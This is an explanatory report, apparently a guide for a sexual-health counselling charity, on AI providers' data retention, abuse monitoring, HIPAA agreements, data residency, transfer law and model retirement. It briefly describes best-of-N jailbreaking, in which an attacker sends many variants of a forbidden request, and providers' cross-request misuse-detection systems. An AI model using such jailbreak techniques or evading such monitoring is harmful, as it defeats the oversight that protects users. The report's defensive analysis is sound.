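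With prompt caching, both companies also briefly store the results of processing a repeated opening, such as the charity's 1,500 tokens of instructions, so that the model does not have to process it again. OpenAI may keep this data encrypted on its machines for up to 24 hours. Anthropic holds it in memory and deletes it soon after it expires.

A model that searches the web, for example to look up a clinic's opening hours, may send details from the patient's message in its query. OpenAI excludes live web search from its business associate agreement (BAA), the contract that HIPAA requires. The BAA can cover a mode that searches only saved pages, if the request comes from a project with zero retention. The older preview version of the search tool ignores the setting for that mode and searches the live web. Anthropic's BAA can cover its basic web search but not its tool for fetching whole pages,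 and the websites that tool visits may record the requests.

US law obliges providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI scans every uploaded image and file for it and, even under zero retention, keeps any image that its classifier flags for manual review. This is a good reason to keep the charity's chat text-only. A 15-year-old might send a photo of a genital rash with an ordinary sexual health question, and the classifier might well flag it.

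In 2022 the New York Times reported a case of this kind at Google. A father in San Francisco had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the photos in his online backup, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google did not restore the account.

Courts can also prevent a provider from deleting data. In May 2025, in the copyright case that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, a magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts on ChatGPT and API customers without zero retention, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu customers. OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, though it had to keep some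 of what it had already saved. During those months, OpenAI would have kept patients' messages from a health service on its default terms, even if the service's privacy notice promised deletion after 30 days.

Finally, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged session for up to two years, even under zero retention or its HIPAA configuration. In the worst case, if its systems flagged every one of the charity's crisis conversations, Anthropic could hold 9,600 of them after two years. It does not publish how often its systems flag counselling conversations.

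### The 2026 dispute over retention

Until the summer of 2026, approved customers could generally use a provider's best model without having their text retained. Anthropic changed this on 9 June for two new models. Claude Mythos 5 was available only to approved partners, and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with additional safeguards, was for general use. The company called them Covered Models and required prompts and replies to be kept for 30 days on every platform that offered them, including those of cloud companies. The terms for its other models did not change.

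Anthropic's argument concerned misuse that cannot be detected from a single request. Its *Data retention practices* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also be detectable only across many requests. The company later added that some misuse came from stolen customer credentials. The argument is therefore relevant even to a contraception chat, because a thief with the charity's access key could run an attack from the charity's account.

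Customers' objections were mainly practical. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that a regulated company has to notify its own customers and amend contracts if another firm holds its data. Many of these companies also restrict who may see privileged or medical information, and wanted their own cleared staff to do any review. TokenKarma quotes a report in The Verge that Microsoft kept Fable 5 out of its employees' internal coding tool because of the retention rule.

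CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* makes the stronger legal claim that healthcare providers and others could not adopt the models because storing the data would violate the GDPR. The GDPR has no such ban, but the charity would have to justify the extra 30 days in its impact assessment. The provider's need to detect cyberattacks is a weak reason for keeping an account of abuse when another model would do the job without keeping it.

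OpenAI responded on 19 August with a preview of Private Safety Processing. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer stores the prompts and replies on infrastructure it controls, and OpenAI's automated systems examine related requests together. If the systems find a risk, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. The customer can then share the text if it wants to appeal. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

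OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that risks often emerge only over time, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), but they differed over who should hold the text in the meantime. OpenAI's preview also had a sales motive, and Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) called it a "competitive wedge". OpenAI's central claim was that it could trace patterns without any employee reading the text. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders could not check this claim until the company published its technical paper. OpenAI's documentation now refers customers to that paper.

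On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a similar system that it had developed with more than 100 customers. Prompts and replies stay in the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of them for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials, and sends alerts to the customer. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use the Fable models with zero retention.

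The system opened to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November, according to *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026). The customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. According to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026), the alerts contain no prompts or replies, and neither Anthropic's nor the cloud company's staff can review the text. The beta runs on Anthropic's own platform, Amazon's cloud and Google's, with Microsoft's to follow.

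With Anthropic's system, the charity would have to pay for storage, keep it secure and find someone to investigate alerts. Anthropic designed the system with banks and large companies that already have security teams. Software run by Anthropic or the cloud company would process every message, so the charity would still need its processor contract and a line in its privacy notice.

### The position in December 2026 for customers with a BAA

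The 30-day rule is still in force, despite CX Today's headline. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models, including Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, the latest, which were added on 9 November. The temporary zero-retention offer covers the three Fable models, but only for eligible customers' "own internal business applications". A chat for the public is hard to describe as internal, so the charity should not count on the offer.

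If the charity ran its chat for a covered American clinic, its access to the strongest models would depend on how it bought them.

| Access | BAA | Strongest models | What the provider keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API with zero retention, on eligible features | OpenAI's | Yes, unless OpenAI excludes the customer from zero retention on a model | Nothing, apart from flagged images |
| OpenAI API with Private Retention | OpenAI's | Yes | Encrypted text, which staff may read only if the law requires it |
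| OpenAI API with Safety Retention | OpenAI's | Yes | Text that classifiers flag, which staff may read |
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft's | Yes | Text for human review, unless Microsoft has approved modified monitoring |
| Anthropic's HIPAA-ready API | Anthropic's | Yes | 30 days of text from Covered Models, and flagged text for up to two years |
| Anthropic's ordinary API with zero retention | Anthropic's | No, unless Anthropic authorises it | Nothing, apart from flagged text |
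| Anthropic's ordinary API with standard retention | None | Yes | 30 days of text from Covered Models |
| Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's own managed service | Not Anthropic's; ask the cloud company | Yes, with retention switched on | Retained text stays with the cloud company |

OpenAI's promise is subject to Private Retention and Safety Retention. OpenAI may withdraw zero retention or modified monitoring from particular customers for particular models after written notice. It can impose Safety Retention only where this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. In both cases, a customer with a BAA can continue sending patient data to the eligible features, even though OpenAI then keeps some of it. The charity should therefore make sure that someone monitors its contact address for these notices.

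Anthropic's ordinary API with standard retention is the easiest option to misuse because it gives access to Fable 5.2 and works normally. Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* excludes it, so a clinic that sent patient data through it would have no BAA coverage for that data. The HIPAA-ready API and zero retention cannot be used in the same API account. An organisation that wants both needs two accounts, and its staff have to know which one may receive patient data.

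The documents conflict on whether Anthropic's BAA covers Claude bought through Microsoft. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists Claude in Microsoft's Foundry as an eligible service for a customer that has a BAA with Anthropic and the HIPAA configuration on its Azure subscription. The guidance on BAAs states that Anthropic's agreement does not apply to services bought through an outside cloud company. A clinic would need written confirmation before relying on either document.

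Anthropic's BAA generally excludes beta features unless the company's feature list marks them as eligible, and that list does not include Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. A clinic should ask Anthropic whether the BAA covers the system before sending patient data through it.

For its British patients, the charity has a simpler choice. It can ask for zero retention on an OpenAI model or on a Claude model outside the 30-day rule. Counselling may not need the strongest model. But Anthropic has added a pair of Covered Models about every ten weeks since June, and as it retires older models, the charity may have fewer Claude models it can use without retention.

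### Why counselling attracts filters and flags

Microsoft's filters grade sexual content and self-harm, and providers' usage policies restrict help with illegal drugs. A chat service for sexual health and low mood deals with all three every evening. One patient asks whether it is safe to take GHB before sex, and another describes cutting herself. A 14-year-old's message about what an adult did to her combines sexual content with a child, which providers treat as among the most serious things a user can send. Classifiers score the text and may not account for the setting that makes it legitimate.

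A mistake in abuse monitoring can lead the provider to store a patient's words for longer, let a reviewer read them or restrict the charity's account. The patient can't see this mistake, whereas she would notice if a filter wrongly cut her conversation short.

Resending the history makes a false alarm more likely to repeat. If the patient in each of the 400 monthly crisis conversations mentions suicide in her first message, the charity's server sends 4,800 requests containing those disclosures, or 2% of its traffic, all from one customer account. Microsoft designed its monitoring to detect recurring content and behaviour that suggest a breach of its rules, but such repetition is normal for a counselling service. If Microsoft finds signs of severe or recurring abuse, it may throttle or suspend an account, even one with modified monitoring, or ask the customer to turn human review back on.

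Most of the evidence that filters interfere with legitimate health conversations comes from individual accounts. One is from the adolescent whose AI therapy tools cut off talk of self-injury, possibly because of a provider's filter. Google's treatment of the father in San Francisco is better documented, but it concerned photographs rather than conversations.

In advertising, for comparison, a large company's moderation can repeatedly misclassify sexual health as sexual content. In 2022 the Center for Intimacy Justice, a US campaign group, surveyed 60 businesses that sell women's sexual health products and services. Meta had rejected advertisements from all of them, and about half said it had suspended their accounts. These figures do not give a typical rate, because the group was campaigning against Meta's policy and businesses that had trouble were more likely to respond.

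None of this shows how often a hosted model's filter wrongly blocks counselling messages, so the charity has to measure that itself. A clinician can review a month's recorded filter errors and count how many of the blocked messages came from patients who needed an answer. With 400 crisis conversations a month, a filter that wrongly stopped one in twenty would cut off 20 people.

The charity can also reduce the risk before launch. When it applies for modified monitoring or zero retention, it should describe the service plainly, including that patients will discuss suicide, abuse and sex and that some will be under 18. It should also ask the provider to confirm in writing that its usage policy allows this. To check incoming messages itself, the charity could use OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a separate service that classifies text for harmful content and for which OpenAI keeps no logs. Each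 check would still send the patient's words to OpenAI, so a classifier on the charity's own server would be more private, and preferable if it detects crises equally well.

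## Where conversations are stored and where the model runs

Under zero retention a provider deletes a patient's words after answering, but a computer somewhere still has to process them to write the answer. Providers sell "data residency" to customers who care where that happens. The phrase blurs four questions:

- Where does the provider store text, such as abuse logs and saved conversations?
- Where does the model run on it (inference)?
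- Where do the staff who may read it work?
- Which countries' courts can order the company to hand it over?

For one message to the charity, the answers could be London, Virginia, Dublin and the United States. A salesperson who answers only the first question can truthfully say that the data stays in Britain.

OpenAI's announcements have mixed up where conversations are stored and where the model runs. *Expanding data residency access to business customers worldwide* promises that requests from regional projects are "handled in-region", then explains this by saying that OpenAI's servers do not store the prompts and replies. A customer could easily take "handled in-region" to mean that the model runs in the region, which OpenAI does not promise in most regions.

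### OpenAI's regions

OpenAI first offered data residency in Europe in February 2025 and added the UK that October. ITPro's *OpenAI announces UK data residency plans* linked the UK offer to a deal with the government and accurately described it as a way to store content in the UK. OpenAI now offers data residency in ten regions. Where this covers only storage, OpenAI may process the text elsewhere and keep it there temporarily.

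| Region | Stores text there | Runs the model there |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes |
| Europe (EEA and Switzerland) | Yes | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes, for GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 |
| India, Japan, Australia | Yes | GPT-6 Luna only |
| UK, Canada, Singapore, South Korea | Yes | No |

Until 10 November, OpenAI offered local storage but not local inference in India, Japan and Australia. That day, its *Versionshinweise* (2026), the German edition of its release notes, announced local inference in those countries for GPT-6 Luna, a small, cheap model. Rediff's *OpenAI Launches In-Country AI Processing For Indian Businesses* (2026) quotes the company's head of enterprise sales in India, who said some businesses had held back from using AI for important work because they needed processing inside the country. OpenAI's data-controls documentation still listed the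 three countries as storage-only after the change, so an auditor should check the release notes as well.

To use any region outside the US, customers need OpenAI's approval for zero data retention or another of its abuse-monitoring controls. This makes the UK region less useful than it looks. With zero retention and a chat application that stores its own history, OpenAI has almost nothing to store in the UK, and it can run the model in another country. Extended prompt caching may also temporarily store text outside the UK.

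If the charity's server sends its encrypted requests to the European or American address, OpenAI also promises that its contractor Cloudflare will decrypt them within that region.

OpenAI's data residency promise does not cover, in any region, what the company calls system data. This includes account details, billing, usage statistics and the schemas that customers write to set the format of a reply. None of this should contain a patient's words, but if a programmer put a patient's name or reference number into a schema, the promise would not cover it.

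OpenAI charges 10% more on residency addresses for eligible models released since 5 March 2026. The charity's 717.6 million input tokens and 48 million output tokens would cost about $1,915 a month on GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-priced model, at the prices in OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) and before any caching discount. The surcharge would add $192. On GPT-6 Luna, the bill would be about $96 and the surcharge less than $10. The surcharge applies to residency addresses in general, so the charity would apparently pay it for the UK region too.

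Since August, customers using a key from a project with no fixed region have been able to choose a region for a single request by adding a prefix to the web address. If one part of the charity's software omits the prefix, the request still goes through, but with no constraint on where the model runs. A project tied to a region is safer, and the auditor should check the address in the live code as well as the project's settings.

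Staff who use ChatGPT for letters or notes come under different terms. OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* limits the promise to run the model in a chosen region to the work done on graphics processors, the chips that run it. OpenAI may extract the text from an uploaded Word or PDF file outside the region. Inference residency for ChatGPT is available only in Europe, the US and the Emirates, so a British workspace cannot have it in the UK.

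### Microsoft's deployment types

On Azure, the customer picks a location for its account resource, which determines where Microsoft stores text, including any text it keeps for human reviewers. The customer then picks a deployment type for each model, which determines where that model runs.

A **Global** deployment can run in any country where Microsoft has deployed the model. A **Data Zone** deployment stays within either the United States or the member states of the European Union. With a **standard** (regional) deployment, Microsoft processes the text within the customer's chosen geography, though it may move work between data centres there. Azure's UK geography has data centres in London and Cardiff.

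A charity with a resource in London and a Global deployment therefore stores its data in Britain, but the model may run anywhere in the world, much as with OpenAI's UK region. Britain is in neither Data Zone, so to use the European one the charity would have to create its resource in an EU country such as Sweden. Batch jobs, which process many requests together at a discount, always run as Global, so if a team analysed last month's conversations that way, they could be processed in any country.

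These promises cover only the models that Microsoft itself hosts, which apparently excludes Claude. Microsoft's commitment on where its reviewers work covers deployments in the European Economic Area but not in Britain.

### The charity's options

The charity could also use OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud, which has sold them since June on Bedrock, its model-hosting service. The selection varies by region. In August AWS announced that GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna would run only on Indian servers (*Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India*, 2026), almost three months before OpenAI offered local inference there itself. A cloud company can therefore keep a model in a country before its developer does, so the charity should ask Amazon what it can run in London. There is a precedent in Britain, where Google announced in 2025 that customers could have its Gemini 2.5 Flash model run entirely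 in the UK.

| Route | Text stored in | Model runs in | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, UK project | UK | Possibly another country | Not GPT-6.1 Sol or Terra |
| OpenAI, Europe project | EEA or Switzerland | EEA or Switzerland | Includes GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna |
| Azure in the UK, Global | UK | Any country where Microsoft deploys the model | Usually the widest choice |
| Azure in the UK, standard | UK | UK | Those Microsoft lists for its UK data centres |
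| Azure in an EU country, Data Zone | The chosen geography | Any EU member state | Those Microsoft lists for the EU zone |
| Amazon Bedrock | Depends on the region | Depends on the region and routing option | OpenAI's and Anthropic's, varying by region |
| Open model on a rented London server | UK | UK | Any open model the server can run |

For most purposes, OpenAI's Europe project is a better choice for the charity than its UK project. It keeps inference in Europe, offers newer models and needs almost no extra paperwork under the transfer rules. The main reason to insist on the UK is a contract with a funder or NHS commissioner that requires it. The charity would then look first at a standard Azure deployment in the UK, and might have to accept an older model because new ones often reach regional deployments late.

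### Rules on sending data abroad

Under the UK GDPR, the charity makes a restricted transfer when it sends personal data to a separate organisation outside the UK, or gives one access to the data from there. For example, a transfer occurs when a reviewer in California opens a log stored in London. Running the model abroad also counts, even if it takes two seconds and leaves no copy, because the foreign computer processes the message rather than just passing it along.

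The charity can make such a transfer freely if the UK government has approved the destination. The approved list includes the EEA countries and Switzerland, so running a model in Frankfurt is legally almost as simple as running it in London. For other destinations the charity usually needs standard contract terms approved for the purpose, which in the UK are the International Data Transfer Agreement or an addendum to the EU's standard clauses. It must also assess whether the other country's law would undermine those terms. The provider normally includes the terms in its data-processing agreement, but the charity has to make or check the assessment.

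Article 49 also allows a transfer with the patient's explicit consent, but regulators treat this as an exception for particular cases. A consent request on the first screen of the chat, which some services will be tempted to add, is a poor basis for 240,000 conversations a year, some of them with people too distressed to weigh a warning about foreign surveillance law.

The United States has partial approval. Under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which the European Commission approved in July 2023, American companies can certify that they follow a set of privacy principles, and European organisations may then send them data without further terms. A UK extension has worked the same way since October 2023. The charity should check that its provider's entry on the US Department of Commerce's public list includes the extension.

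The framework's definition of sensitive data does not mention sexual orientation, so the British government tells senders to label data about it as sensitive. The charity cannot label individual sentences in a live chat, but it can state in the contract that all the conversations are sensitive.

The EU's Court of Justice struck down two earlier arrangements of this kind, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020. It rejected Privacy Shield largely because American intelligence agencies could collect Europeans' data without adequate limits or remedies. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the current framework on similar grounds. The EU's General Court dismissed his case in September 2025, and he appealed to the Court of Justice the next month. The appeal does not suspend the framework.

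His argument gained some force in January 2025, when the new administration removed three members of the oversight board that the framework relies on, leaving it without a quorum. The framework also relies on safeguards in an executive order, which a president can change. A service that relies on the framework should therefore have standard clauses in the same contract as a fallback. If the model runs in Europe, far less data would have to move if the framework fell, but system data and support access may still involve the American parent company.

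### Laws that fix where health data may be held

The GDPR does not require health data to stay in a particular country. Some health laws do, and they differ in whether they cover only storage or also processing.

Texas Senate Bill 1188, passed in 2025, has since January 2026 required the organisations it covers to keep electronic health records physically in the United States or its territories, including records held for them by cloud companies or other contractors. The Texas definition of a covered entity is much wider than HIPAA's and can include organisations that only store or analyse health information. Penalties start at $5,000 per violation for negligence and rise to $250,000 for deliberate violations for financial gain. If the charity ran a chat for a Texas clinic and the clinic's staff consulted the transcripts, storing a copy in London could well break this rule. Because the law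 covers where an organisation maintains records, it is arguable whether it applies to a model abroad that stores nothing.

France requires organisations that host health data for care providers or patients to hold HDS certification. The version adopted in 2024 requires hosts to store the data within the EEA. It does not ban access from elsewhere, but hosts must disclose such access and any exposure to foreign laws that could force them to hand over data. A French counterpart of the charity would need a certified host for its conversation database. It should also ask whether the model provider's certificate covers the exact service it uses, since a company may certify its servers but not its AI products.

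Australia's My Health Records Act bars the operators of the national record system, and certain contractors, from holding or processing its records abroad. A clinic that uses those records needs both storage and inference in Australia. For most other health information, the Privacy Act lets an organisation send data overseas after taking reasonable steps to protect it, and usually holds the organisation responsible for what the recipient does.

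Section 393 of Germany's fifth social code also covers processing. Care providers and health insurers may use cloud services for patient data in Germany, elsewhere in the EEA, in Switzerland or in a country that the European Commission has approved. The cloud company must have an establishment in Germany and a C5 security attestation. OpenAI's UK region would be hard to justify to a German hospital because OpenAI does not commit to where the model runs.

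### American warrants and European servers

Authorities in one country can sometimes obtain data stored in another. In 2013 American prosecutors demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and the company fought the warrant up to the Supreme Court. Congress ended the dispute in 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act, under which a communications or cloud provider subject to US jurisdiction can be required to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever the data is stored. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Anthropic are all American companies and therefore subject to US jurisdiction.

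In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without French approval. He said he could not, but that this had never happened.

The risk that US authorities will obtain messages from the charity's British patients is small. US prosecutors normally need a judge's warrant, based on probable cause, to get the content of messages. A UK-US agreement in force since 2022 lets each country send orders for data directly to the other's companies, and American orders under it may not target people in Britain, although US authorities can still use other legal routes. The risk is greater for American patients, because women in states with abortion bans may ask the charity about abortion pills. In 2022 Meta complied with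 a Nebraska warrant and gave police private messages about such pills between a mother and her teenage daughter, and prosecutors used the messages as evidence against both.

Zero retention is the simplest defence, because a provider cannot hand over text it has not kept. Providers also sell customer-held encryption keys and "sovereign" clouds as defences.

With customer-held keys, the provider encrypts the text it stores and the customer can withdraw the key. This protects only stored text, because the model needs the message in readable form to compute a reply, and the provider's computers hold it in that form while they do so. The European Data Protection Board examined this case in its 2021 recommendations on data transfers and could not identify an effective technical measure where a cloud company needs readable data and foreign authorities have excessive powers to access it. OpenAI's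 version covers the data its features store and works with key services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A charity with its own key system would have to copy its keys to one of those three companies, all subject to the CLOUD Act. The keys would protect almost nothing in a chat with zero retention, because almost no text is stored.

Specialised chips reduce the risk of exposure by keeping text encrypted in memory while the model runs, but the customer still has to trust the provider's software and the chip maker.

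The label "sovereign cloud" covers several ownership arrangements. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026, with separate German companies and staff resident in the EU. But Amazon still owns it, so an American court could decide that the parent company controls the data. In France, Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, sells Microsoft's cloud software, and S3NS, a Thales subsidiary, sells Google's. Their European ownership makes an American warrant much harder to enforce, though both companies depend on American suppliers for updates.

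France's cybersecurity agency awards a qualification called SecNumCloud, which caps non-European shareholdings in cloud providers and requires protection from non-European law. The cloud provider S3NS obtained it in December 2025. A health service considering a qualified cloud has to check which models run there. Developers that sell proprietary models on ordinary Azure or Google servers need not license them to a European operator, an obstacle that open models avoid.

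Even full European ownership of a provider doesn't always protect data from foreign court orders. In 2025 an Ontario court upheld an order requiring the French company OVHcloud, which has a Canadian subsidiary, to give Canadian police customer data held on servers in France, Britain and Australia. British courts can likewise order the charity to disclose its own conversation database, wherever the model runs. The charity can limit what a court could obtain by storing fewer conversations and keeping them for less time.

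### What European health bodies have done

In 2019 the French government created the Health Data Hub, a national platform that gives researchers access to health data, and hosted it on Microsoft's Azure cloud. In October 2020 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, refused to suspend the hub but accepted that American authorities might demand the data, and asked for stronger safeguards. The health minister promised to move the platform off Microsoft within about two years.

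The move did not happen in that time. In a decision published in January 2024, the French data-protection authority, the CNIL, allowed the Hub to put a new research database called EMC2 on Azure for three years. It regretted that no provider beyond the reach of foreign law could meet the Hub's needs in time. In July 2025, nearly five years after the minister's promise, the government was inviting bids for an interim replacement. The Hub's managers had built their tools around Azure's services, so a provider that offered only storage could not replace Azure.

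The NHS in England was more permissive. Its 2018 guidance allowed health and care organisations to host patient data in the UK, the EEA and other approved countries, and in the United States under Privacy Shield. When the Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield in 2020, organisations that had used European data centres had less to change than those that had relied on it.

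## Fixing a model version and preparing for its retirement

When the charity's clinicians approve the chat, they approve the replies of one model version. Providers release new versions every few months and switch off old ones. The charity therefore has to keep the approved version for as long as it can and have a replacement ready before the provider switches it off.

### Aliases and snapshots

A snapshot is a dated version of a model, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. An alias is a shorter name, such as gpt-4o, that the provider assigns to a snapshot. If the charity's server requests the alias, the provider decides which version generates the patient's answer.

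An alias may not point to the newest snapshot. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user listed gpt-4o as pointing to the August 2024 snapshot, although OpenAI had released a newer one that November. Providers can also change the model behind an alias. OpenAI did this on 24 June 2026 with chat-latest, which follows the model in ChatGPT, so services using that name got a new model with no change to their code.

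Some undated names are not aliases of this kind. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, claude-opus-4-5 and claude-opus-4-5-20251101 are the same model, but later models such as claude-opus-4-6 appear only under undated names. The charity should ask whether the weights behind a name like claude-opus-4-6 can change.

On Azure, the charity names each deployment and chooses the model version in its settings. The charity's code may contain only the deployment name, so an auditor may have to open the settings to find the version. OpenAI's API returns the model's name with each reply. The charity should store that name with the conversation so that clinicians investigating a bad reply know which version produced it.

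### What a snapshot leaves open

Naming a snapshot fixes the weights. For models in general release, but not for preview models, Microsoft promises that the weights and the programming interface will not change, and that security patches to the software running the model will not affect its output.

The provider's filters are separate programs, and the provider can retrain or reconfigure them while the snapshot stays the same. A message about self-harm that got a reply in October could therefore be blocked in November. Changes to chips or serving software can also alter replies slightly, and replies often vary from run to run even without such changes. The charity can notice larger shifts by recording its error codes and repeating a few fixed test messages each week.

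Providers also retire features around a model. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for reusable prompts, which let customers store their instructions on its servers. A charity that kept its 1,500 tokens of instructions there had to move them into its own code. OpenAI's evaluation service was due to close the same day.

Providers can also remove request settings. Anthropic has removed the temperature setting from the latest version of its API. Claude 4.7 and later models reject any temperature other than the default, even under earlier API versions. If the charity had lowered the temperature to keep its replies consistent, its requests would fail when it moved to one of these models.

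### Evidence that versions behave differently

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. Accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to follow an instruction to reason step by step. The share of sensitive questions GPT-4 answered fell from 21% to 5%. Many of those questions invited offensive or unlawful answers, so refusing was often right, but the June version also explained its refusals much more briefly.

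The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that a change in behaviour is not necessarily a loss of ability. The study had counted some of the June version's code as faulty only because the model wrapped it in formatting marks. The objection is fair, but changes in behaviour still matter to a health service because its software and instructions depend on how the model behaves. A curt refusal can also drive away a frightened patient, even if the model is able to answer.

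In a more recent comparison, *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 2,005 decisions in cancer care. They built 1,586 of these from the treatment guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of American cancer centres. In many, the right answer was to ask for a missing test result before choosing a treatment. A fixed program scored the answers, and two oncologists agreed with its scores in 93% of 245 checks.

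Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, released in February 2026, did worse on the guideline questions than Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in June 2025.

| Guideline questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Share answered correctly | 23.0% | 15.8% |
| Acted when the guideline required stopping for information | 56 | 158 |
| Chose a treatment before confirming that the patient was eligible | 48 | 173 |
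| Stopped to ask for more evidence | 155 | 4 |

The newer model had become more inclined to act. This would matter in the charity's chat, because good advice for the patient who missed two pills depends on which pill she takes, when she missed them and when she had sex. A model that answers before asking about these may confidently give her the wrong advice.

The comparison is limited because Gemini 3.1 Pro was a preview and the researchers gave every model the same instructions. A team that rewrote its instructions might have recovered some of the loss. On the other 419 questions, from published case reports on colorectal cancer, the two Gemini versions scored almost the same. The open models GLM-5 and GLM-5.1 were level on the guidelines, but GLM-5.1 scored 33.8% on the case reports, against 20.7% for GLM-5. A service can therefore learn little about its own task from a provider's claim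 that a model is better overall.

When OpenAI was considering whether to retire a model in 2025, its employee Ted Sanders wrote that regressions were unavoidable for some uses, especially where "prompts were originally tuned to the quirks of the older model" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The charity will have spent weeks on this kind of tuning.

### How much notice providers give

The companies use different terms for withdrawing a model. OpenAI calls a model "deprecated" once it has announced the end date and "shut down" after that date, while Microsoft and Anthropic call the final stage "retired". In every case, a deprecated model still answers requests.

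| | Ordinary rule | Faster removal | A request after the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months' notice for general models, 3 for specialised variants, and as little as 2 weeks for previews | If safety or compliance concerns require it | Fails, unless the customer has bought dedicated capacity |
| Microsoft (Azure) | Retirement 18 months after launch, with a reminder at least 60 days before | Emergency retirement over security or compliance problems | Fails with error 410, unless Microsoft has upgraded the deployment |
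| Anthropic | At least 60 days' notice for publicly released models | No such clause in its retirement policy | Fails with error 404 |

Microsoft's rule looks the most generous because the customer knows the end date from the start, and Microsoft does not extend it. But new customers lose access after 12 months, and some models have shorter lives. As of June 2026, Microsoft planned to keep GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 for only about 12 months each.

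Anthropic gives the least notice, although it publishes a date before which it will not retire each current model, usually a year after release. In 2025, its notices ranged from about two months to six. In 2026, every retirement for which it set a date came with 60 to 62 days' notice. Its retirement policy has no emergency clause, but a contract may separately let a provider suspend a service, so access is not guaranteed during the notice period.

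Retirement dates also depend on the seller. Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service set their own schedules for Claude. Anthropic states that its dates apply to Claude on Microsoft's platform, but Microsoft's June schedule listed 19 October 2026 for Claude Opus 4.5, three months before the date Anthropic later announced. A health service using a cloud platform should plan around the earlier date until the seller confirms the later one in writing.

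### What Azure does on the day

For ordinary Azure deployments, the customer chooses one of three upgrade settings.

Under the OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable setting, Microsoft upgrades the charity's deployment when it makes a newer version the default, even though the old version may have months left before retirement. The deployment's name stays the same and the charity's software reports no error. Because each request is independent, one version could answer a patient's sixth message and another her seventh.

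With OnceCurrentVersionExpired, the deployment keeps the approved model version until it is retired and then moves to the replacement. If the charity has done nothing by then, patients will start talking to a model that none of its clinicians have checked.

With NoAutoUpgrade, every request to the deployment returns error 410 once the model version is retired. At the charity's volume, one day of failure would affect about 670 conversations, 13 of them crisis conversations.

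With Microsoft's setting, the charity must therefore choose between an unreviewed model and no model. For the crisis conversations, a clear message with a helpline number and a route to a person is probably safer than an untested successor, so NoAutoUpgrade is the better setting if the charity has built and tested that fallback. If the patient would only see "something went wrong", OnceCurrentVersionExpired is less bad. OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable is a poor choice here because the charity gives up control of the upgrade date and gains nothing.

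Deployments with reserved capacity, which Microsoft calls provisioned, never upgrade automatically. The customer has to migrate them.

### GPT-4o's retirement

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is an example of these rules in practice. Many services built on it, and their access ended at different times depending on where they bought it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces that GPT-4o will leave ChatGPT on 13 February, with no change to the API |
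| 31 March 2026 | Azure retires the two older GPT-4o versions on regional deployments and upgrades those set to upgrade |
| 22 April 2026 | OpenAI announces the end of the oldest GPT-4o snapshot in its API, with six months' notice |
| 1 October 2026 | Azure's retirement date for the last GPT-4o version |
| 14 October 2026 | OpenAI announces the end of the two remaining snapshots, along with GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini |
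| 23 October 2026 | OpenAI's shutdown date for the oldest snapshot |
| 14 January 2027 | OpenAI's shutdown date for all the rest |

The notice period from 14 October to 14 January is three months, half of OpenAI's minimum for a general model. OpenAI had published the six-month rule by August, before the decision. Its three-month rule for specialised variants does not obviously apply, since its examples of such variants are chat, coding and research versions. In a notice dated 1 October, two weeks earlier, OpenAI gave GPT-5.1 the full six months.

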